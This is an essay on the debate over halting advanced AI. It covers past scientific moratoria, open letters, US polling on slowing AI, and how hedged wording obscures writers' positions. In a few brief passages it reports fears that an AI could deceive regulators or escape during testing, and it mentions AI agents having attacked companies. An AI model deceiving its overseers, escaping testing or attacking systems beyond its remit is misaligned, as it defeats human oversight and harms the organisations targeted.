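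Another reader said that experts could approve particular kinds of system during a moratorium as they came to understand them, without waiting for proof that all AI is safe. The most dangerous kinds would remain illegal. Barnett objected to stopping the whole technology and waiting, but not to lasting rules against dangerous systems if people knew how to write them. Tegmark makes a similar distinction, since he would let companies keep building tools such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such exemptions would preserve more of AI's benefits during a long halt, but they wouldn't make it easier to stop people from secretly training the forbidden systems.

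The MIRI draft treaty partly confirms Barnett's view of enforcement, since officials would have to monitor researchers as well as chips. It would probably have to become more intrusive as training became cheaper, though it would not need a world government. Barnett's objection is strongest against a worldwide halt that lasts for decades, and weak against a two-year pause with a firm end date or a domestic law that covers a handful of companies.

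### Who would still be allowed to do the research?

Ball objected that scientists can't show a system is safe without building large parts of it. A ban that ends when the evidence is good enough must therefore allow somebody to gather that evidence. Ball expected governments to exempt one "specially sanctioned group", which he said would be a monopoly and perhaps a global cartel run by governments.

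That group could become dangerous even if its members were careful scientists. They would have the only working examples of the world's most powerful technology, and outsiders would have no comparable system to check their claims against. They might also have a large say in whether to end the ban, and ending it would end their monopoly. If they built superintelligence, they or the governments in charge of them would be the first to control it.

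A race might concentrate power as much as a halt would. Only a few companies can afford to work at the frontier today, and if self-improvement gives the leader a lead that nobody can close, one company or country could end up with just as much power and fewer people watching it. Ball's objection therefore favours racing only if competition would keep several developers close in capability.

Under Tegmark's licensing system, any company that met the safety standard could go ahead, so there would be no single exempt group. He expects companies to compete to meet the standard first, as drug companies do. This works if companies can gather evidence of safety without building the dangerous system. If they can't, regulators must either license several groups to do dangerous research or choose one.

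The MIRI draft prevents a research monopoly by exempting nobody from its limit on training. This also stops researchers from learning anything from larger models, so the halt may last longer. Plan A instead lets several companies continue under joint inspection. More people could check the work than in Ball's scenario, but the American and Chinese governments would together control the chips and set the limit, so his word "cartel" would still apply.

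Ball's objection is strongest against a long ban whose end depends on experiments that the ban makes illegal for nearly everyone. It doesn't apply to a short pause in which everyone stops training and then resumes. Nor does it apply to waiting periods or limits on how companies divide up their computing power, because several companies would keep working at the frontier.

### Four earlier moratoria

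Scientists and governments have halted dangerous or controversial research before.

| Halt | Who imposed it | How long it lasted | What ended it or kept it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Leading biologists, by a voluntary appeal in July 1974 | About seven months | Scientists agreed on safety precautions in February 1975 |
| Gain-of-function research on three kinds of virus | The US government, by withholding new funding from October 2014 | Just over three years | The government adopted a new review process in December 2017 |
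| Cloning a human baby | Many governments, mostly from 1997 | Still in force in many countries | National laws, medical risk and little demand |
| Nuclear testing | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, from November 1958 | Almost three years | The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and a 1963 treaty then banned tests in the atmosphere |

The pause in recombinant DNA research is the most encouraging case. Biologists had learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments until they understood the hazards better or had ways to contain them. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive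 outside a laboratory. AI researchers have also warned about their own work, but they have no equivalent of the weakened bacteria. The biologists also had far less money at stake, and no rival country was about to gain a decisive lead.

Gain-of-function research deliberately gives an organism new abilities. The 2014 pause covered experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or help them spread between mammals through the air. The government said it would use the time to assess the risks and benefits and write a new policy, and it did. In the debate, Tegmark compared this research with AI that improves itself, and asked why only the biological research has binding rules. The comparison is apt because researchers in both fields might create the danger they are studying. But the American government paid for much of the virus research and could halt it by withholding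 money, which wouldn't stop a private AI company. The pause also ended without settling the matter, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind.

Restrictions on human cloning come closest to the indefinite ban that Barnett feared. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private researchers to hold off. Many countries passed laws against it, although the United States still has no federal law. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. These bans have lasted without a global police state, but they are easy to keep because cloning a baby is medically dangerous and brings no wealth or military power. Even so, in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, breaking a related taboo. His violation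 didn't threaten the rest of the world, whereas a single violation of a ban on superintelligence might.

The halt on nuclear testing is the closest match to an international halt on AI because it involved rival powers. Barnett lists the 1958 moratorium among those that later became permanent, but it broke down before that happened. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A country that prepares during a halt can move very fast when it ends, and so could an AI company with spare chips and new algorithms.

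The treaty the three countries signed in 1963 has lasted. It has no end date. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so the signatories could keep developing weapons. Other countries could also detect an atmospheric test from far away by its fallout. France and China didn't sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. A limit on AI training would be harder to check from a distance, and its members would give up more because they would have to stop improving the technology itself. A halt between rivals therefore seems more likely to break down, as the 1958 moratorium did, than to last indefinitely.

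## What open letters and polls show about support

A halt needs political support to begin, and probably to last. People who want to slow AI down say they already have that support, and cite open letters from experts and polls of the public. Both are easy to misread, because someone who signs a letter or answers a pollster agrees only to specific wording. The requests in the three best-known letters are very different.

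| | March 2023 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | *Statement on Superintelligence* | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Addressee | AI developers, then governments if developers didn't act quickly | Nobody in particular | The US government |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Prohibit superintelligence until it has scientific and public backing | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research |
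| Immediate effect on development | A pause | A ban on one kind of system | None |

### The 2023 letter and the pause nobody defended

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked every AI developer to begin immediately a pause that outsiders could verify, and to use the time to write shared safety rules. The pause would have allowed most work on AI to continue. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

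Nobody who signed the letter promised to pause alone. Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. This didn't strictly contradict the letter, since he had asked for everyone to pause and that never happened, but it showed that his signature was not a commitment to stay out of the race.

Many signatories didn't even want the pause they had asked for. In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI, which produced the essays by Belrose and Barnett discussed earlier. Scott Alexander, who later helped to write Plan A, sorted the opinions into five categories:

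- A simple pause lasts six months, or perhaps somewhat longer, and then ends.
- A surgical pause comes just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the best models to study, and lasts almost as long as the leading country's lead over its rivals.
- A regulatory pause lasts until governments have set up an agency that can check new frontier models.
- A total stop has no planned end. Its supporters fear that an AI could deceive regulators or escape during testing.
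- No pause means continuing at the present rate.

The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the simple pause, even though many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway, so a short pause might achieve nothing, or it might help China catch up and lead to a sudden jump in capabilities at the end. Alexander concluded that the letter was a watered-down compromise, which people had signed to show support for one of the other positions.

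One participant said afterwards that the terms had been surprisingly misleading, and that many opponents had opposed something supporters weren't suggesting. They also thought that nearly all the disagreement came from different predictions rather than different values. If so, a signatory and a critic might agree on when a halt would be justified and disagree only on whether that time had come.

### The 2025 statement

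The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition without specifying who should impose it, though only governments can pass one. More than 700 people had signed it when the Future of Life Institute announced it, including five Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, President Trump's close ally Steve Bannon and an adviser to the Pope. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also names Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter. The head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu also signed.

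The statement doesn't set out the details of a law, and people with such different politics would probably disagree about them. The podcaster Nathan Labenz explained his signature in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, his introduction to the debate between Tegmark and Ball. He opposes a rush to superintelligence, especially one relying on recursive self-improvement. But he is wary of a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, and he accepts that a ban in only one country would carry competitive risks. He doesn't think anyone yet knows enough to write perfect policy language. He signed to help make it widely known that many well-informed people think the race is a bad idea.

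Tegmark, whose institute organised the statement, agreed during the debate that he meant the kind of licensing system described earlier. Licensing overlaps with a ban because it forbids whatever the regulator hasn't licensed. But the regulator could license a system that most of the public didn't want, which the statement rules out.

Tegmark also argued that anyone who rejects the statement must think companies should be free to build superintelligence without a consensus that they can control it, but that doesn't follow from a refusal to sign. Ball opposed the statement mainly because he thought the idea of a ban was too vague. He said in the same debate that the dangers Tegmark worries about are possible but less likely than Tegmark thinks.

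### The 2026 letter

*Pacing the Frontier* came from employees of the AI companies. They say that AI could help create a much better future, but that this isn't guaranteed. They also say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. In their view, society "may need the option to buy time", but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools to slow everyone together don't exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

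The signatories do not yet ask anyone to slow down, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* on the day of publication. Some later accounts misreported the request. Deseret News (2026) said the signatories wanted to slow the development of AI models until people were sure they could control them. Townhall said they had urged the industry to pace the frontier, though they had addressed the government.

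*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the launch-day list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total later passed 1,300. Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% of the three together. The other 96% didn't necessarily disagree, since some may never have seen the letter and others may not have wanted to take a public position on their employer's business.

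Seventy of the launch-day signatories added comments, which show how much they disagree:

- David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every future he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the present pace was dangerous yet.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.
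- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advanced.
- Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down means moving more of the industry's effort into safety, not reducing the pace of research. That kind of slowdown might not delay more capable systems at all.

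Ball, who had joined OpenAI since the 2025 debate, also signed. He said he didn't know whether or when it would be necessary to slow AI down, but that having no plan for doing so "would be negligent". This didn't contradict anything he had said against a ban, though a reader who knew only that he had rejected one letter and signed the next might think he had changed his mind.

### Why people who disagree sign the same letter

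The 2026 letter attracted signatures by asking for tools to carry out a slowdown, which are needed both by people who want one now and by people who might want one in two years. The main reasons to refuse are a belief that slowing down could never be right, or that the tools would be useless or dangerous in themselves. Zvi admires this approach. He says the letter separates preparing for a slowdown from starting one, avoids the word "pause", and doesn't describe the full danger.

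Nate Soares of MIRI dislikes the last of these choices. He thinks a typical reader will take the phrase "address emerging risks" to mean stopping models from hacking companies, while some signatories mean preventing human extinction. Zvi agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but thinks this was the right choice, because a blunter letter would have had fewer and less important signatories.

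The 2023 letter also united people who disagreed, but it did so by asking for something between their positions. Someone who wanted a total stop and someone who wanted a surgical pause years later could both think six months was better than nothing. A signature on that letter therefore shows which direction a person wanted to move in, but not much about how far. A signature on the 2026 letter is better evidence that the person agrees with the text, but the text is more modest. The 2025 statement avoids disagreement by leaving its terms undefined, so two signatories could support the same prohibition and disagree about which systems it covers.

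Even a careful summary can make a letter sound more confident than it is. IFP, a think tank in Washington, divides the 2026 letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that building the option to pace is a good response. The division is useful because someone might accept the second claim and reject the third. But the first claim overstates the letter, which says only that the companies *believe* they *could* be close, and they may be wrong about that.

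### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that works with the Associated Press, 64% of adults said so, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Wiblin cites similar figures, 67% for too fast and 2% for too slow, without naming the pollster. Neither result shows what people want done, because someone who says AI is moving too fast may want a ban, hope that companies will slow down voluntarily, or think that nothing can stop it.

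In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The rest, almost a third, weren't sure or didn't answer. CBS News polled 2,051 adults in the same week. The headline finding in its report, *Will AI harm humans?*, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

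Other polls seem to show that most Americans want to stop it. Common Dreams reports that Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters on Sanders and Casar's pause and ban. They supported the plan by 68% to 25%, with 63% of Republicans in favour. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in the same month as its statement, 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. The Townhall article by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute cites a September poll in which most respondents, including most Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence. Thayer doesn't name the pollster or quote the question, so readers can't tell whether the halt had an end date or what other options respondents had.

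Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The clearest evidence comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey in which the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June to choose between pairs of policies. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no rules by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. But they preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%.

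These answers are consistent if many voters like standards best, a ban second and no rules least. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of them must rank the options this way, since 66% and 63% add up to 129%. Such voters would tell one pollster that they support a ban and another that they don't. Many of the 68% who backed Sanders and Casar's plan could be such voters, because the result doesn't show what they would have chosen if offered strong safety standards.

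Part of the gap between 63% and 21% may arise because only one question called the ban temporary. The institute ran a cleaner test on data centres, keeping the wording of the ban the same and changing only the alternative. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was a centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when it was a centre with mandatory safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute's poll has a related problem. Besides the 64% who wanted an immediate pause, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% endorsed both a pause and continued development. Some may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, but others probably just agreed with whatever sounded cautious. Only 5% wanted developers to build expert-level or superhuman AI as quickly as possible. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark said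 that 95% of Americans in a new poll didn't want a race to superintelligence. If he meant this poll, his figure counts everyone who didn't choose the fastest option, including anyone undecided.

### Putting a price on caution

Polls that mention a drawback still find large majorities for AI safety rules. Wiblin says that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep these rules even if development slows down. The figure matches a 2025 Gallup survey that asked about rules for AI safety and data security together, so some respondents may have been thinking of their privacy. And people who accept slower development as a side effect of rules haven't said they want a slowdown for its own sake.

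Another possible drawback is falling behind other countries. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety while 23% chose staying ahead. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from the same week, asked people to choose between safety and innovation without mentioning other countries, and safety led by 76% to 12%, with 11% unsure. Mentioning the rest of the world may have drawn more people to the alternative, but the share choosing safety was almost the same. The comparison is rough because the two polls sampled different groups and may have handled undecided people differently.

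| Poll | Choice or question | Cautious answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Would slowing AI be good or bad? | 55% good | 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Safe development or staying ahead of the world? | 73% safe development | 23% staying ahead |
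| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety or innovation? | 76% safety | 12% innovation |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Sanders and Casar's pause and ban | 68% for | 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or no rules? | 63% ban | 17% no rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban or mandatory standards? | 21% ban | 66% standards |

None of these questions describes the choice a government would face if it halted alone. "Safe and responsible" development sounds attractive, and people can choose it without giving up anything specific. Pollsters could pose a harder question by asking whether people would support a one-year halt if China carried on and caught up. AP-NORC came closest to testing this. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and just under half said the same about competing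 with China. But people rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to say which they would sacrifice.

The polls also differ on who is most worried. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, while in the AI Policy Institute's survey the parties were only two to six points apart on the main safety questions. The institute found far more concern among people over 65 than among those under 35, but AP-NORC found more among people under 30 than among those over 60. A writer's claim that AI safety unites the parties or divides the generations may therefore depend on which survey they read.

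### How much people care, and whom they trust

A voter can support a policy without letting it decide their vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Of those surveyed, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but didn't put AI in their top two. Only about one in 14 of those who expected extinction did, hardly more than among all voters.

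Some respondents may not fully believe what they told the pollster, or may think that politicians can't do anything about it. The survey also took place before the attack on Hugging Face. Wiblin estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash in November's elections, which would suggest that voters have begun to care more.

People who want regulation also disagree about who should do it. In a December 2025 poll, Fox News found voters divided among the technology industry itself (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). Only 11% chose the president. In September 2026, most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. These results may not conflict, because respondents to the first poll seem to have had to pick one overseer, while those in the second could support several.

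### What AI researchers prefer

People choose whether to sign an open letter, so a survey is a better guide to what researchers in general think. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question was what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress (only 5% chose "much slower"), 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress.

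AI researchers were therefore much more evenly divided than the public is now. But they answered in late 2023, when the best models could barely complete tasks of a few minutes and no AI agents had attacked other companies. Their work also gave them a personal interest in faster progress. The July 2026 letter shows that hundreds of people at the leading companies are now worried enough to ask for a way to slow down, though it can't show how opinion has changed among those who didn't sign.

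### From support to policy

The polls are good evidence that Americans would support binding safety rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, having no rules was the less popular option in every comparison. Polls by Reuters/Ipsos and AP-NORC, which don't campaign on AI, also found widespread concern. The evidence of public support for a ban is weaker, because a ban seems to be popular only when people aren't offered a milder option. A government that imposed one might lose support if its opponents proposed strict standards instead.

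A president can veto a bill that the public supports, and overriding the veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. If they held exactly those numbers and all voted to override, they would need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them.

Opinion also can't show that a halt would work. Voters can decide how much risk they are willing to accept and what they would give up to reduce it, but they have no special knowledge of whether inspectors could find hidden chips in China or how much capabilities would jump when a halt ended. The employees who signed the 2026 letter know more than most people about how quickly AI is taking over research, but few are experts on treaties. IFP examined their claims and found evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but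 much less understanding of how much it would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be. It still thought some preparation was justified.

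## How hedged wording leaves a position open

Unlike people who sign letters or answer pollsters, commentators choose their own words, and they often leave out what a reader would need to tell opposition to one halt from opposition to all of them. A full position on a halt answers six questions:

1. What would the halt restrict? Someone may want to stop the training of larger models but leave chip factories alone.
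2. Who would impose it? A person who distrusts Congress might accept a halt that companies agreed among themselves.
3. When would it start, or what would trigger it? "Not now" is compatible with "as soon as AI can do AI research unaided".
4. How long would it last? A supporter of six months may oppose a halt that lasts until scientists agree.
5. Would others have to join? Many people would accept a halt that bound China and reject one that didn't.
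6. Is the writer judging whether a halt would be good, or whether anyone could carry it out?

Most statements answer two or three of these questions. For example, the invented sentence "Congress should pause frontier training until we have reliable safety tests" covers what to do, who should do it and for how long. It leaves open whether the writer would wait for an alarming incident first, would drop the idea if China refused to join, or thinks Congress will ever do it.

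### A writer who states his conditions

Holden Karnofsky answered nearly all of the six questions in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He was then at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and had spent months promoting responsible scaling policies. A company with such a policy promises to pause if its models become dangerous before its protections are ready. People had asked him to say publicly whether he favoured an AI pause.

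His answer depended on the kind of pause. He described the pause he would want if everyone shared his views, then said he was much less sure about the partial pauses that campaigning might produce. Researchers might move to countries without restrictions, for example, or a badly designed ban might end in a sudden jump in capabilities. He gave one example of a partial pause he would probably welcome and one he would not.

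| Question | Pause he would want if everyone agreed with him | Pause he would call probably good | Pause he would call bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would it restrict? | General improvements in AI, the hardware for large training runs, and algorithms that contribute to either | Training runs larger than those of the best existing models | Larger training runs |
| Who would impose it? | Governments worldwide | The US Congress, with broad public support | A US president, by executive order |
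| When would it start? | At once | Soon, by implication | Soon, by implication |
| How long would it last? | Until people could go further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then again before the next dangerous step | Until there was a convincing scientific way to limit the risks | Probably until the other party took power |
| Would others have to join? | Yes | No | Not stated |
| Good, or possible? | Good, but he knew that others didn't share his views | Probably good, with "very low confidence" | Bad, though he called this a guess |

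The two partial pauses restrict almost the same thing, and neither would slow chip production or the search for better algorithms. Karnofsky supported the one set by law, though he expected weak enforcement at first, because a law with public support might last and would show other countries that the United States was serious. He opposed the one set by executive order, which the next president could cancel. A headline could therefore accurately say either that he "supports a pause on large training runs" or that he "opposes" one.

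Karnofsky wasn't campaigning for any pause, and he worried that people might mistake this for opposition to outcomes he supported. He also wrote, about his work on company policies, that agreeing that certain conditions would justify a pause doesn't mean agreeing that no others would. He thought government regulation would also be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules.

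He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One commenter who agreed with much of the post wondered how far these ties explained his preference for company policies over an immediate pause. The ties are a fair reason to question his judgement, but his stated conditions are still clear. He stated them in 2023, so a reader would need newer evidence to say what he thinks now.

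### What a sentence suggests without saying

When a writer leaves gaps, readers fill them by inference. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker suggests by saying it, which he called an implicature. He argued that listeners normally assume a speaker is cooperating, and so is giving enough information, has evidence for it, keeps to the point and speaks clearly. If a remark seems to break one of these rules, listeners look for a belief the speaker might hold that would make it cooperative.

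In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job. The letter mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher knows the student well and knows that the employer wants to hear about philosophy, so the employer concludes that the teacher has something unwelcome to say and would rather not write it down. The teacher implicates that the student is no good at philosophy, although everything in the letter may be true.

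Readers may infer a writer's position from what a policy essay leaves out. Suppose a columnist writes, "The Sanders bill would be a disaster for American science." The claim is about one bill, but readers may conclude that the columnist opposes every kind of halt, because they might expect a columnist who wanted a different kind to mention it. That inference is reasonable for a long essay on what to do about superintelligence, but weak for a short column about the bill, where other proposals would be off the subject.

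"We can't pause while China is racing" leaves open whether the writer would support a pause if China stopped. The writer might have five more objections and have picked the one most likely to persuade. A reader can test this by imagining that China has stopped and checking whether anything else in the text would still count against a pause.

Readers also confuse "infeasible" with "undesirable". Someone who writes, "No government could enforce a worldwide halt", is making a prediction about enforcement and might wish it were false. The confusion is understandable, because people who regret an obstacle often say so. Amodei made his position clear by calling a pause both infeasible and undesirable, but few writers use both words.

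Grice offers a way to check what a writer is committed to. Speakers can cancel an implicature (something they suggest but don't state) without contradicting themselves. A critic who writes "No government could enforce a worldwide halt" can add "and I wish one could" without contradiction, so the first statement doesn't commit the critic to opposing a halt. Adding "and several governments could" would be a contradiction because it denies what the critic stated.

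A writer may also be vague because they don't know the answer. In another of Grice's examples, a man planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives, and his companion replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The companion knows this is too vague to help, so the man concludes that his companion doesn't know the town. Similarly, a writer who expects that "some form of restraint" will be necessary may not have worked out which form. Other people openly decline to answer, as an employee might when asked about their company's plans.

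Reporting an argument can also leave the writer's own position open. "Supporters say a halt would give safety researchers time to catch up" commits its author only to the claim that supporters say this. The author might agree, might be about to rebut the argument, or might be describing the debate. A reader who quotes the sentence out of context can easily make the author seem to support a halt.

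Irony can reverse a sentence's meaning. Suppose a critic writes, "By all means let us pause, and trust every dictator on earth to do the same." Taken literally, this supports a pause. Grice explains that when the audience can see the speaker doesn't believe the literal words, it looks for a closely related claim, usually the opposite one. This requires background on the speaker that a search engine or a hurried reader may lack. Even readers who notice the irony learn only that the critic rejects a pause that relies on trust, and the critic might still accept one with inspectors.

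Grice admits that several beliefs may explain a remark equally well, in which case there is no single correct answer to what the speaker implied. He also allows that a speaker may quietly break the rules of conversation and mislead people. That is a bigger problem in politics than among friends, since a politician who wants votes from both sides may be glad if each side draws a different conclusion.

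### Words that blur a claim

In *Hedges*, the linguist Lakoff (1973) defined hedges as words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He argued that many sentences are true to a degree between 0 and 1. As a rough illustration, he suggested that "he is tall" is true to degree 0.3 of an American man who is 5 feet 7 inches and 0.8 of one who is 5 feet 11. "Sort of tall" fits men of middling height best and is false for really tall men. A person who "sort of supports" a pause therefore claims some support but suggests that it isn't full.

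Some hedges change which features of a thing count. According to Lakoff, Richard Nixon was "technically" a Quaker but not one "strictly speaking". He met the formal definition but didn't have the religious and ethical views that people expect of a Quaker. "Technically" usually suggests that something important is missing. So if a critic writes, "The company's six-week delay is technically a pause", the critic probably thinks the delay falls short of a proper pause. A critic who wrote "strictly speaking" instead would be accepting it as one.

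A sentence can also combine two hedges, as in "A pause would arguably be premature". "Arguably" lets the writer mention a judgement without quite accepting it. "Premature" suggests that a pause may be right later, but the writer doesn't say what would make it right. The writer can later deny having either opposed or supported a pause.

### How readers take words of probability

Most of Lakoff's hedges indicate how well something fits a description. Words such as "probably" and "unlikely" instead express the writer's confidence, and people disagree widely about how much confidence each word expresses.

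In March 1951 the CIA's Sherman Kent and his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates approved a report that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked him what odds the board meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the other board members, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20, although they had all agreed to the same sentence.

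Kent wanted analysts to use a few phrases with fixed meanings. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, give or take six points, and "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12. His opponents, whom he called "poets", defended expressions such as "may well" because these hint at odds that the evidence can't support. Kent regarded this as fudging. In a review of the book *War and Chance*, Heard writes that Kent campaigned for 14 years without persuading the CIA to adopt a common vocabulary.

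A larger survey, reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, confirmed that the problem went beyond one board. In it, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers gave a probability for each of 41 expressions, or said that no number would fit. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people chose a figure within ten points of the most common one. Only 16 expressions passed. Among analysts, 90% put "probably" close to 75%. "Might" fell short at 66%, "possibly" at 53% and "serious possibility" at 49%.

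Wark also asked about whole sentences from intelligence reports. In one, a government was "not committing itself" to a defence based on a single weapon. Analysts' estimates of how likely that government was to adopt such a defence ranged from 0 to 90%, and only 18% of the analysts gave an estimate close to the most common one. Political writers use the same phrase. If a senator's office announces that she is "not committed to a pause", some readers will conclude that she is against it and others that she hasn't decided.

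The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, gave its phrases for probability official meanings, as Kent had wanted. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether this worked. They asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability the IPCC meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could consult the official table of meanings. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each phrase, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

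"Very likely" officially means more than 90%, but a quarter of the volunteers took it to mean less than 70%. "Unlikely" officially means less than 33%, and "very unlikely" less than 10%. Among people who saw no numbers in the text, the median estimate for both phrases was 33%. With numbers in the text, the median fell to 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely". The share of estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%. Access to the table helped only a little, perhaps because tables are easy to ignore.

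Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, later found the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people understood the phrases as the IPCC did, and 40% did when they also saw numbers. Budescu wants the IPCC to print numbers beside its phrases and to redefine the phrases to match how people already use them.

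These results suggest that vague words can make people look more moderate than they are. If a critic calls it "very unlikely" that a halt would work and means 5%, many readers will assume something nearer 33% and think the critic could easily be won over. A supporter who calls a halt "very likely" to be necessary will also seem less convinced than they are. But the experiments didn't test statements about AI policy, and readers of those may already have strong opinions about the writer.

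It is unclear how much readers' own opinions affect how they interpret hedged wording. In the Illinois experiment, people's environmental attitudes didn't consistently affect how they understood the phrases. But according to FERN, one of the researchers on the international study said that people let their opinions colour their perceptions. If that also happens with AI, supporters and opponents of a halt could read the same hedged sentence and each conclude that its author was on the other side.

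### Can language models do better?

A researcher who wanted to sort thousands of essays on AI might use a language model for stance detection, which means labelling each author as for, against or neutral towards a particular target, such as a bill. The model has to distinguish stance from tone. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy.

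Models identify people's views fairly well when those views are stated plainly. *MMDS-Bench* (2026) tests them on replies in social media conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with F1 scores of 85 for agreement and 87 for disagreement. F1 combines how often a model's labels are right with how many of the real cases it finds, so a model would score about 85 on agreement if 90% of its "agree" labels were right and it found 80% of the replies that agreed. Models did substantially worse on rarer and subtler attitudes.

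Language models have more trouble with indirect statements. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026) found that models judged stances better when the text named its target than when they had to infer it. *StanceFlip* (2026) tested whether models could predict a change of stance in conversations with sarcasm or visual metaphors. GPT-4o scored about 55%, though it dates from 2024 and newer models may do better. It did much worse at identifying what had caused the change, which suggests that it sometimes predicted correctly without using the actual cause.

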